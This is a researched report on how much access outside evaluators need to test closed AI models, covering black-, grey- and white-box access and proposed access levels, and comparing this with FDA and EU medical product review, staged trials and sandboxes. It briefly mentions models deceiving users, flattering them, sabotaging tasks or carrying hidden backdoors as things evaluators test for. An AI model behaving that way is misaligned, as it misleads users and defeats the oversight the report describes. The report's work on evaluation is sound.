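# How Much Access External Evaluators Need to Test AI Models

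## What does access mean when an outsider tests an AI model?

External evaluation of an AI model is testing by people who do not work for the company that built it. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, non-profit organisations such as METR, and private firms such as Irregular all do this work. Most leading models are closed, meaning the developer keeps them on its own servers and everyone else uses them through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. An outsider can judge a closed model only by what the developer lets them see and do, which is called access. Access covers which versions of the model the evaluator may query, which internal states and documents they may read, which tools the model has during the test, and how long the arrangement lasts.

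Suppose a microbiologist on an evaluation team asks a new model for help making a pathogen spread more easily, and the model replies that it cannot assist. The team has learned almost nothing about what the model knows. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but have learned during safety training to decline such requests. A filter, a separate classifier that screens questions and answers, may have stopped the exchange. Or the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, may rule out the subject.

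If the team can switch the filters off and ask again, a changed answer suggests that the filters were responsible. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that ordinary querying gives no way to study a filter separately from the rest of the system. Reading the system prompt shows whether it contains an instruction to decline. To identify a learned refusal, the team needs a reduced-mitigation model, a version without some or all of the usual safeguards. One kind is the helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse. If that version writes a sound protocol, the original model had the ability too. The chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers, can also help evaluators tell a refusal from a true limit of ability, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access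 to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

If the helpful-only version also fails, inability becomes the more likely explanation, but the team still cannot be sure. A better prompt or fine-tuning (further training on relevant examples) might have worked. Trying to get a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation, and nobody knows when they have done enough of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) states that the worst thing an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the worst harm the system could do. A test that misses a dangerous ability gives a false negative, and much of the case for wider access is that it would make false negatives less likely.

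### The model, the system and what evaluators test

The filter and the system prompt in this example belong to the system, not the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines a model as the neural network that comes out of training, including its architecture and its weights, the numbers that determine how it processes an input. A system is an application built on that model, with a user interface, data pipelines, safety filters and a setting in which people use it. Many systems can use the same model, and their risks differ. A refusal the model learned in training carries over to each of them, while a filter protects only the system that runs it.

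Evaluators test a model's capabilities, propensities and safeguards. Capability tests measure what the model can do at its best, such as whether it could help develop a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. Propensity tests measure what it tends to do, such as deceive users, flatter them or sabotage a task. In safeguard tests, evaluators attack the protective measures to see whether they hold. Hurel and colleagues add human-uplift studies, which assess how malicious actors could use a model to carry out harmful tasks in real life. These studies are similar to capability tests, but they include the person using the model.

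The refusal the microbiologist received means something different in each kind of test. It counts as a success in a safeguard test, at least for that attempt, but as a missing measurement in a capability test. In a propensity test, it is informative only if the model produced it rather than a filter. Evaluators therefore need more than one version of the same model. Brundage and colleagues separately list the production version with every mitigation in place, for testing real-world behaviour, and a low-mitigation version for testing capabilities, so that refusals do not distort the scores.

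### Black, grey and white boxes

The usual terms for depth of access come from software and security testing, and Casper and colleagues adapted them to AI. Black-box access lets an evaluator design inputs, send them to the model and analyse the outputs. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model. They can inspect its weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a particular input) and its gradients (which show how a small change in a weight or an input would alter a chosen score), and they can fine-tune it. Grey-box access is anything in between, and Casper and colleagues stress that it varies widely in degree.

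Token probabilities are a common example of grey-box access, and a little arithmetic shows what they add. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For every candidate token *i* it computes a score *z_i*, the logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p_i* = exp(*z_i* / *T*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j* / *T*)

Here *T*, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. A black-box tester sees only the token that comes out. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving one particular dangerous reply. A tester who draws 1,000 samples has about a 90% chance (0.9999 to the power of 1,000) of never seeing it. A tester who can read token probabilities can feed that reply through the model and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to calculate how likely it is. This works only for a wording that the tester already has in mind, so it does not replace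 sampling.

Casper and colleagues also coined two terms. By their account, de facto white-box access lets an evaluator do everything white-box access allows, indirectly through an interface, except copy the model's parameters. Outside-the-box access is information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as source code, documentation, training data, deployment details, and the findings of internal tests. It is separate from the scale that runs from black-box to white-box access. An evaluator could have all of this information and still be unable to run a test prompt, or have the weights and be unable to examine the training data.

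How much access an evaluator needs is a separate question, which Bucknall and Trager (2023) had taken up a few months earlier in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. Developers had begun to keep models such as GPT-4 behind APIs, and one proposed response was structured access, a controlled interface that gives researchers the minimum access they need. Nobody had established that minimum, so Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 safety papers to see what kinds of access each had relied on, and interviewed 12 researchers. They sorted the results into sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and "meta", which covers training data, snapshots from different points in training, and other background.

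They found that simple sampling was enough for many evaluations at the time, though the researchers doubted that it would be enough for future models. The complaints about missing information were stronger. In one case that Bucknall and Trager report, a researcher had explained a model's odd behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it with human feedback. After publication, credible sources told him that the developer had not. This undermined his explanation, though not his observations. More queries would not have helped him much, because he needed to know how the model had been trained.

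### Depth, information and time

Charnock and colleagues apply that lesson in their taxonomy, which divides access into three separate quantities: access to the model, information about the model, and time.

They distinguish between no access to the model before release, black-box access, grey-box access and white-box access. They define black-box access broadly. It includes helpful-only versions, checkpoints from various points in training, the raw chain of thought and the ability to turn the filters off, because in all these cases the evaluator still only sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, token probabilities, some view of activations and the filters' verdicts. White-box access also lets the evaluator change internal states and fine-tune with a loss function of their own design, which determines what the further training rewards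 and penalises.

Information comes in four kinds (training data, deployment configuration, internal evaluations and safety mitigations), and a developer can share each at a minimal, substantial or comprehensive level. For internal evaluations, the minimal level means the developer only makes assertions about its own results. For example, OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones. At the substantial level, the evaluator learns the method, sample size and confidence intervals. At the comprehensive level, the evaluator gets full reports, including the transcripts of the developer's own attempts to break the model.

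Time limits what evaluators can do with the rest of their access. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses. They rely on existing prompts and public benchmarks, and usually have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. The outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. The three quantities interact, but one cannot replace another. A team with only a few days can make little use of a large set of internal reports. Even with the full training dataset, an evaluator would find it very hard to detect a backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that only a special input triggers, by querying the model.

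The authors then bundle the three into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When the authors think it suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, chain of thought and filters that the evaluator can switch off | System prompt, the model's tools and permissions, broad topics in the training data, assertions about internal tests, safeguards and their performance figures | At least 20 business days | Minor updates; new models with low systemic risk |
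| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on custom data, sampling controls, token probabilities, filter verdicts | Adds tool configurations and sampling settings, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Adds full activations and gradients, custom loss functions, direct access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the datasets, design of the agent software, full internal reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability; release decisions that depend on the result; cases where privacy-preserving tools make white-box access safe |

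Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three phrases in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and they think developers can provide AL2 today. AL3 is more speculative because, as far as they could tell in January 2026, no external evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. They worked from public information and acknowledge that actual arrangements may differ.

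The labels for the access levels are imprecise. AL1 is described as giving "minimal" information, yet it includes the architecture and performance of the safety filters, which the paper's own scheme classes as substantial. AL2 is described as giving substantial information, yet it offers no more than AL1 on training data. The advice on when to use each level is also circular, because the right level depends on how far the model's capabilities have jumped, which is partly what the evaluation is meant to measure. A developer would have to choose a level based on its own internal tests, and if those tests missed something, the external evaluators would have too little access to catch it. Starting one level higher in doubtful cases would ease the problem, but it would weaken security somewhat and take more staff time.

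### Seven types, and a quarrel over grey

Hurel and colleagues borrowed the three levels and spread them over a longer list. They wrote for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security institute in London, after workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists, and with Google's support. Their list has seven types of access:

- query and inference: the model's outputs, processed or raw;
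- reading model internals;
- writing to model internals, which includes fine-tuning and changing safety controls;
- configuration, such as system prompts;
- training and evaluation data;
- environment and scaffolding;
- computing infrastructure, meaning the servers and networks on which the model runs.

RUSI's list includes environment and scaffolding as a separate type of access. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of action, making it an agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps. Charnock and colleagues treat the scaffold mainly as information, something the developer may describe to the evaluator. In RUSI's list, the evaluator gets the ability to run code, extended API access and authentication tokens at AL2, and the full infrastructure and network configuration at AL3. The difference matters because an evaluator who has only a description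 of an agent's tools cannot watch the agent use them.

The RUSI paper keeps the names AL1 to AL3 but changes some of what they cover, and other papers also move items between levels. A dash in the table means that the paper gives no level for that item.

| Item | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities or logits | Grey-box | Grey-box (AL2) | Grey-box | AL2 |
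| Raw chain of thought | – | Black-box (AL1) | Grey-box | AL2 |
| Helpful-only model | – | Black-box (AL1) | Outside-the-box | – |
| Fine-tuning on custom data | White-box | Grey-box (AL2) | Outside-the-box | AL2 |
| System prompt | – | Minimal information (AL1) | – | AL2 |

Three papers, all co-authored by Stephen Casper, put fine-tuning in three different categories. The chain of thought is harder to classify because both placements make sense. It is an output, since the model writes it, but it also gives a partial view of how the model reached its answer, and developers often keep the raw version private. Hurel and colleagues were sorting access by security risk, which may be why they placed it higher.

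*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns incident investigation, uses "grey-box" to mean access to the deployment surface: server logs, system prompts, and records of an agent's actions and tool calls, but not the model's weights or training data. Those with this access are typically companies that run someone else's model. It might not include token probabilities, and an evaluator with grey-box access in Casper's sense might never see a log.

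"AL1 access" in a contract includes the raw chain of thought under one scheme but not under another, and "grey-box testing" in a report could mean almost any level of access. An itemised list of what the evaluator received is longer but much less likely to be misread.

### Testing a model, auditing a company, certifying a product

Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, verification and auditing, though people often use "test", "audit" and "certify" interchangeably. Evaluation measures or characterises the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and ends in an assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. They grade audits by AI Assurance Levels, which express how much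 confidence to place in the findings and are easy to confuse with AL1 to AL3, which describe the access needed to test a model.

An auditor needs quite different access from a tester. In the case of the refused microbiologist, a tester wants the helpful-only model. An auditor may want that too, but also wants to know who inside the company can switch the filter off, whether anyone reviewed the decision to release, and whether the published figure for the filter's success matches the internal one. An auditor could not learn any of this from white-box access to the weights. Brundage and colleagues list board minutes, approval emails, incident reports and staff interviews as sources for it.

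Certification requires showing that a product meets a set of legal requirements, through a procedure called a conformity assessment. For AI systems in high-risk uses, EU law assigns this assessment to the provider or to a notified body, an organisation that a member state designates for the purpose. Hurel and colleagues distinguish this from model evaluation because it covers a deployed system and the rules of its sector. For example, a recruitment tool could pass its conformity assessment without anyone testing what its underlying model can say about pathogens.

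## How do medical regulators decide what they must see?

Before a company sells a new drug or high-risk medical device in the United States or the European Union, it must convince a regulator, or a body designated by a regulator, that the product works and is safe enough. How much it has to show depends on how much harm a failure could do, how new the product is, and what the company claims for it. The maker of a new cancer drug submits data on individual trial patients and opens its factory to inspectors, while the maker of a plain bandage usually submits no test results. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI companies, that an auditor's access should be in proportion to the scope of the audit and the level of assurance it has to provide.

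Unlike most AI evaluators, medical reviewers seldom test the product themselves. The company runs the trials and laboratory work, and the regulator's staff study the results and check the records behind them. They therefore mostly need access to documents, data and premises, which is close to what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access.

### Drugs: the application and the records behind it

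The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve a new drug after reviewing a New Drug Application, and federal regulations specify what the application must contain. The company describes the drug's ingredients, how it makes the drug and how it tests each batch. It reports its animal studies and its research on how the body absorbs and clears the drug. For the clinical trials, it supplies the protocols (the plans written before each trial began), full reports and the statistical analysis.

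The company also supplies data on individual patients, today mostly as standardised electronic datasets. For every patient who died during a trial or dropped out because of a harmful event, it adds the complete case report form, the record the trial staff filled in. The FDA can ask for the other patients' forms.

Patient-level data lets the FDA's statisticians redo the company's analysis. Suppose a company reports that its drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points on average, but the average leaves out 40 patients who stopped taking the drug early. A reviewer who has only the report can ask whether leaving them out changed the result, but needs the dataset to put them back in and recalculate.

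Recalculating does not help if someone recorded the data wrongly or made them up. FDA inspectors therefore visit some of the hospitals and clinics that ran the trial and compare the submitted data with patients' charts and laboratory reports. A large trial can have hundreds of these sites, so the FDA chooses a sample to inspect. Inspectors may also go to the factory to check that the company makes the drug the way it described and that the original laboratory records match the figures in the application.

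The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates many new medicines for the whole EU, has usually seen less. *EMA Evaluates Access to Raw Data from Clinical Trials* explains that the agency's clinical assessment relies mainly on summaries and study reports, in a format that does not let assessors analyse the results further. The law allows the agency to ask companies for raw data at any time, according to Citeline's *EMA To See If Reviewing Patient-Level Data Can Speed Up Drug Evaluations*. The EMA (2022) uses "raw data" to mean individual patient data in a structured electronic form that assessors can re-analyse directly.

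In September 2022 the EMA began a pilot in which companies could volunteer raw data from clinical studies. Pink Sheet's *EU Extends Pilot On Using Raw Data In Medicines Reviews* reported that an interim review in October 2024 found the data had improved decisions, and that regulators extended the pilot until further notice. The evidence is thin because the pilot had included ten procedures, the companies had volunteered, and part of the finding came from a survey of the participants. Psarelli's *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot* (2025) schedules a further report for the last quarter of 2026 and estimates that new EU pharmaceutical legislation will not come into force before 2028.

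Capacity probably explains part of why the European and American agencies look at different material. An agency without the statisticians and software to analyze a dataset gains little from receiving one, and Psarelli lists capacity and capability among the matters the pilot was set up to explore. Harm cannot explain the difference, because a bad drug does as much harm in Europe as in America.

### Secrets that only the regulator sees

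The company that applies to sell a drug may not know everything that is in it. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) gives the example of a gel capsule whose manufacturer does not want to share its ingredients or how it is made. The FDA needs those details to assess any drug sold in the capsule.

The FDA uses drug master files to review a supplier's confidential information without disclosing it to the drug company. The supplier sends the details straight to the FDA and gives the drug company a letter that allows reviewers to consult the file for that company's application. The FDA judges whether the file's contents support that application, but does not approve the file itself. If a reviewer finds a problem, the FDA discusses the details with the supplier and tells the drug company only that a problem exists. A supplier that changes its process must notify the companies that rely on the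 file.

Similarly, many makers of AI devices build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another firm trained, and know little about its training. In an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the FDA raised the possibility of a master file for such models. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, lists what the file might hold: the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, test results for different groups of patients, its guardrails, and a commitment to give notice of updates. Filing would be voluntary. It would not authorise the model for any use, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported, and device companies would still have to show that their own products are safe and effective.

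According to Innolitics, the FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the file useful anyway. A capsule maker has a good reason to file because its customers are drug companies, which cannot get approval without the information. Medical devices are a small part of the market for a leading AI model, so its developer could decline to file and lose little.

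### Three routes to market for a device

Medical devices range from tongue depressors to pacemakers, and US law sorts them into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices and some Class II devices need no submission before sale. The rest generally reach the market by one of three routes.

| Route | Which devices | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | Low to moderate risk, with a comparable device already on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to the earlier one, which is known as the predicate |
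| De Novo request | Low to moderate risk, with no predicate | The FDA's controls for that type of device are enough to give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | Class III, the highest risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness from the device's own evidence, usually including clinical trials; the FDA normally inspects manufacturing as well |

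How much a company must show the FDA depends partly on how novel its device is, even when the risk is the same. A company with a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market, can rely on what the FDA already knows, and the reviewer concentrates on the differences between the two devices. A company without one has to build the case from the start, but if it succeeds, competitors can use its device as a predicate. The FDA has cleared most AI-enabled devices through 510(k), the route for devices with a predicate, often with limited clinical evidence.

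The weakness of the 510(k) route is that small differences add up. A device can resemble a predicate that resembled an older one, and so on for several generations, without anyone comparing the newest device with the first. The same could happen with AI models. Charnock and colleagues consider their shallowest access level suitable for minor updates, but a developer that releases ten minor updates in a row may end up with a very different model that outsiders have examined only at that level.

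### Basic and Enhanced documentation for software

FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) recommends what a company should submit when a device contains software. The company may take another approach that satisfies the law, but reviewers can ask for more if they need it. The guidance recommends Enhanced Documentation, the higher of two levels, if a software failure or flaw could create a probable risk of death or serious injury to the patient, the user or someone nearby. Otherwise Basic Documentation is enough.

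The company judges this risk before it accounts for any safeguards, and it has to consider foreseeable misuse and poor cybersecurity. The word "probable" rules out purely hypothetical dangers. The FDA warns companies not to submit risk assessments with unrealistically low estimates of how often software will fail. If a company cannot properly estimate the probability of a failure, it may have to treat the failure as certain.

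A pacemaker company can know what would happen if its software stopped without knowing how reliable the software is, so the FDA can set the depth of review before anyone has seen the test results. This avoids the circularity in Charnock and colleagues' access levels for AI, which depend on what testing finds.

A company's claims about its software can change the documentation level. In the guidance's examples, an over-the-counter app that alerts people to a possible irregular heart rhythm needs only Basic Documentation, because its maker does not claim that no alert means no disease, and the app does not replace ordinary diagnosis. Software that raises a sepsis alarm in critical care needs Enhanced Documentation, because a missed alarm could kill a patient. The device's legal class does not alone determine the level. An implanted sensor that measures pressure in the pulmonary artery is a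 Class III device, but it can qualify for Basic Documentation because the danger comes from the implant and the procedure rather than the software, which runs on an external reader.

The levels differ mostly in how much of the design and testing record the FDA receives.

| Material | Basic | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Software description, risk file, requirements and architecture diagrams | Submitted | Submitted |
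| Design specification, which explains how the software meets each requirement | The company keeps it; the FDA may ask for it | Submitted |
| Development and maintenance practices | A summary, or a declaration that the company follows parts of the IEC 62304 software standard | Adds the full configuration and maintenance plans, or a broader declaration |
| Tests | A summary of all testing, with the full protocol and report for the complete system | Adds full protocols and reports for individual components and for how they work together |
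| Version history and known faults | Submitted | Submitted |

Neither list includes source code. The FDA counts code inspections as a way to verify software, but the manufacturer does them. So even for a pacemaker, the reviewer ordinarily reads a specification and test reports instead of the code.

Two of the documents required at both levels would be useful to an AI evaluator. In the list of known faults, the company must include every defect it decided not to fix, its reasons, and an assessment of how the defect could affect patients. The version history ends with the version the company will release, and the company must explain any differences between that version and the one it tested. External evaluators of AI models often test a pre-release version, and with a similar explanation they could tell whether their results still apply.

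A reviewer who works from documents depends on the company's honesty and on the quality of its tests. The law gives some protection against dishonesty, since lying to the FDA is a federal crime and inspectors can ask to see the original records. It gives less protection when an honest company's tests miss something. FDA reviewers also consider when documents were written, and may doubt that a company controlled its design process if it produced the design records long after the software.

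### What a European notified body reads and tests

The EU has no central agency that approves medical devices. For most devices above the lowest risk class, the manufacturer chooses and pays a notified body, the kind of organisation that the EU's AI Act also uses for some high-risk systems. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sets how many of the manufacturer's files the notified body must review.

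Under the procedure in Annex IX, the notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system and reviews the technical documentation for every Class III device and most Class IIb implants. For other Class IIb devices, it reviews the documentation for at least one representative device from each generic group, and for Class IIa devices, at least one from each broader category. Manufacturers of most Class I devices declare conformity themselves. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa unless a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health (Class IIb) or death or irreversible deterioration (Class III).

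Annex X gives manufacturers of Class IIb and Class III devices an alternative called type examination. The manufacturer provides its documentation and a specimen that represents what it intends to produce, and the notified body tests the specimen or arranges for a laboratory to do so. "Representative" therefore describes a physical product here, rather than a choice of files as in Annex IX. Because testing one specimen cannot show that later units will match it, the manufacturer also needs a separate check on production under Annex XI. Under Annex IX, the notified body can also run physical tests during its review or require the manufacturer to run them, and it normally tests samples during unannounced visits, at least once every five years.

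Type examination is the part of medical certification that most resembles an AI evaluation, because an outsider examines the product itself. It suits software in one respect, since every copy of a version is identical, but the manufacturer can replace that version the following week.

### When the device keeps changing

In the United States, a company that significantly changes an approved or cleared device normally has to make a new submission to the FDA. This rule suits a hip implant better than an AI model that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

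The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, finalised in August 2025, applies this to AI. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan contains the changes the company intends to make, the method by which it will develop, validate and introduce them, and an assessment of their effects. For example, a company might plan to retrain a scan-reading tool for a new model of camera, and commit to a test set and a pass mark in advance. The reviewer approves the test before the new software exists. The company runs the test later and keeps the results, so the FDA has a say in how the company checks each new version but does not examine the version itself.

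In January 2025, the FDA also published broader draft guidance on AI in devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It covers what a company should submit about its model, its data, how it validated the device and how it will monitor performance after sale. The draft includes an example of a model card, a short standard summary of what a model does and how well. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA listed finalising it among its top priorities for the next twelve months.

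### A worked example: software that reads retinal photographs

Suppose a company wants to sell software that examines photographs of the retina and tells a family doctor whether a diabetic patient needs to see an eye specialist. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so a missed case could do permanent harm. The 2023 guidance uses retinal diagnostic software with an AI algorithm as an example of a device that needs Enhanced Documentation. Similar products are already on sale, so the company can probably use the 510(k) route.

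The main evidence is a study that compares the software's answers with those of specialists. Suppose the study includes 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease. If the software catches 180 of them, its sensitivity is 90%. If it also flags 80 of the 800 healthy patients, its specificity is 90%. From these counts, the reviewer can calculate that the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from roughly 86% to 94%. The company and the FDA can discuss beforehand whether that is good enough.

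| What the reviewer ordinarily sees | What the reviewer ordinarily does not see |
|---|---|
| The intended use, users and patients | The source code |
| The type of model and how the company developed it | The model's weights, activations and gradients |
| Which populations the training data came from, and when, where and how the company collected it | The full set of training images |
| What the company did about bias and other limitations | The development team's informal discussions |
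| The risk file, requirements, architecture and design specification | A working copy of the software to try out on new images |
| Test protocols and results, from single components to the whole system | The clinics' own patient records, unless inspectors visit |
| The comparison with specialists, including results for different groups of patients | How later versions perform under a change control plan, unless the FDA asks |
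| Known faults, version history and any change control plan | |

The FDA reviewer does not even have what AI evaluators call black-box access. Anyone with a chatbot account can put more questions to a leading AI model than the reviewer puts to the retinal software. But the reviewer knows far more about how the company built and tested its product, and has the legal power to reject it.

That can be enough because the question is narrow. The company claims that the software finds one disease in one kind of photograph, and a study on suitable patients can measure how often it does. Counting the 20 missed cases doesn't require understanding how the network works. The study can still mislead if its patients differ from those the software will be used on, so the reviewer needs to know where the data came from and how the results vary between groups.

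### Does the comparison hold for a general-purpose model?

The retinal software has a defined use and an endpoint, which is the outcome the study will measure. The company chooses the endpoint before the study begins, and the regulator accepts it as relevant. A general-purpose chatbot has no defined use or endpoint. People use it to draft wedding speeches, fix software and ask about chest pain, and an evaluator who studies one of these uses learns little about the others.

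The FDA has run into this problem with medical products built on generative AI models. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes how these products accept open-ended inputs and may answer the same question differently each time, which makes it unclear where their intended use ends. MedTech Dive reported that the possible inputs and outputs may also be too numerous to test. According to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, the FDA's paper cites recent studies that found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device regulation.

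One answer is to regulate a specific use of the model. A general-purpose model has no endpoint, but a product that uses the model to adjust insulin doses under a doctor's supervision can have one. The FDA's discussion paper proposes to evaluate the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, not the foundation model alone. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that introduces the paper, stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

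Covington (2026) explains that, under the scheme in the paper, a product's risk depends on how independently it acts and on what happens if someone relies on a wrong answer. Advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain carries much more risk than advice about treating poison ivy, which carries little, even though both are only information. Innolitics notes that an instruction is still an instruction if the company adds "talk to your doctor".

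The company would then test the product much as medical schools test students. According to Hall Render (2026), it would set the scope, scoring rubrics, expert judges and pass marks in advance. Where a question has no single right answer, the standard could be a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a typical clinician. The company would also test whether the product stays within its intended use when users try to manipulate it, and would count refusing too much as a failure. Depending on the risk, it might then try the product on past cases or with real patients.

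The FDA set a partial precedent in December 2025, when it cleared a product from UpDoc that uses a language model for a narrow function under clinical supervision. Innolitics describes the product as a conversation on the outside with a fixed protocol on the inside. The model talks to the patient but does not devise the treatment. This makes the endpoint easier to define, but it also makes the case weak evidence about products in which the model decides more.

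The bounded-use reply is convincing for medical products, although products and their uses can depart from what the regulator reviewed. American doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for purposes the FDA never reviewed, and users may push a chatbot beyond its approved task. The developer of the underlying model can also update it without the device company's agreement. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a firm that helps companies get devices cleared, supports that exchange and has a commercial interest in lighter requirements before sale. Monitoring works best for errors that occur often enough to notice and whose effects are limited enough to correct.

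It is much less useful for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the first failure might be catastrophic. An evaluator can still define an endpoint for that risk, such as the share of volunteers who complete a difficult laboratory procedure with and without the model's help. But nobody has a complete list of the procedures to test, and regulators and developers have not agreed how large a difference would be acceptable. The FDA reviewer mainly needs to know how the retinal software performs across ordinary patients, and a good study report can show that. The AI evaluator instead needs to know the most that a determined person could get out of the model, which an average from the developer's own tests cannot reveal. Documents of the kind the FDA receives are useful for answering that question, but they cannot replace access to the model.

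## What do staged trials and regulatory sandboxes add to a review of documents?

A regulator who is unsure about a product has to decide how much to inspect, which may include the reports, the raw data, the factory, and perhaps the product itself. Separately, the regulator has to decide how many people the product may reach while evidence is still coming in. Reading a company's application is a form of inspection. A staged trial limits the product's reach by letting a small group use it under close watch and admitting more people as the results hold up.

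A regulator can decide how much information to review separately from how many people may use a product. It could read everything about a drug that nobody has taken, or let a thousand people use software without examining how it works. More reading cannot always replace a trial, because documents can't record what happens when people use a product until someone has used it.

### Clinical trials

Before a company gives a new drug to people in the United States, it sends the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plan. The company may begin the trial 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order that stops a trial from starting or continuing. An ethics committee must also approve the trial. The drug is then tested in phases, each with more participants than the last.

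| Phase | Question | Usual size | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What doses can people tolerate, and how does the body handle the drug? | 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers | Serious side effects at doses too low to be useful |
| 2 | Does the drug seem to work in patients, and at what dose? | Up to several hundred | No sign of benefit, or side effects that outweigh it |
| 3 | Does it do better than a placebo or the existing treatment? | 300 to 3,000, sometimes many more | Early results that show harm or make success very unlikely |
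| 4, after approval | What rare or delayed harms appear in ordinary use? | Several thousand, plus reports from doctors and patients | New warnings, limits on use, or withdrawal from sale |

The company can stop at any point, and so can the FDA. Many large trials also have a data monitoring committee, a group of independent experts who can compare the results of the treatment groups while the trial is running. In this respect the committee has more access than the company's own trial team, which usually cannot see the comparison because knowing who received the drug might bias its work.

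Most drugs fail somewhere along the way. BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, put the likelihood that a drug in phase 1 would eventually win approval at 7.9% for 2011 to 2020, and the average journey at 10.5 years. The study behind those figures covered 9,704 development programmes, according to CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020*. For 2014 to 2023, Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives a success rate of 47% for phase 1, 28% for phase 2, 55% for phase 3 and 92% for the final application. Multiplied together, they give the overall rate:

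0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 ≈ 0.067, or 6.7%

Of 1,000 drugs that enter phase 1, 470 reach phase 2, about 132 reach phase 3, 72 reach the application stage and 67 reach the market. If regulators had approved every drug that passed phase 1, 470 would be on sale, including 403 that the later stages stopped. The review of the final application stops only about six of those 403.

That comparison is unfair to the reviewers, because companies run the later trials largely to satisfy them and seldom apply with a drug they expect to fail. Not all 403 drugs were useless or dangerous, either, since companies also drop programmes to save money. But the biggest loss comes in phase 2, when researchers first properly test whether the drug helps patients. Reading the phase 1 files more closely would not have shown which 28% would get through.

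### Investigational exemptions for devices

The equivalent for medical devices is the investigational device exemption, which lets a company supply an unapproved device for a clinical study. If the device poses a significant risk, both the FDA and an ethics committee must approve the study. For other devices, the ethics committee's approval is enough. The company submits its earlier test results and its plans for running the study and monitoring patients. It may not market the device or claim that it is safe and effective. The company must report any unexpected serious harm within ten working days of learning of it, and must stop the study if the harm points to an unreasonable risk.

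The FDA can also approve a study in stages. Suppose a company wants to implant a new heart device in 200 patients but has not finished its durability tests. The FDA could let it treat 20 patients first and the other 180 only after the tests are complete. This limits how many patients could be harmed while the device's durability is still uncertain.

Software that only gives a diagnosis is often exempt from most of these rules if doctors confirm its answer by an established method. A company with a new program for reading retinal photographs could run it in a clinic for months while a specialist examines every patient as usual. The program's mistakes go into the study's results but don't affect anyone's treatment. Engineers call this shadow mode, and it is probably the cheapest form of staged trial.

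### Financial and medical sandboxes

A clinical trial tests whether a product works. A regulatory sandbox is an arrangement for trying a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, often to work out what rules should apply to it as well as whether it works. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks, insurers and other financial firms, opened an early and widely copied sandbox in 2016.

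To enter the sandbox, a firm has to show that its idea is new and could benefit consumers, and that it needs the sandbox and is ready to test. The firm and an FCA case officer agree a plan that limits such things as the number of customers and the length of the test. The FCA can grant a restricted licence, give individual guidance, waive some of its own rules, or state that it does not expect to take action if the firm keeps to the plan. At the end, the firm reports what happened. It can then apply for a full licence, change the product or give up.

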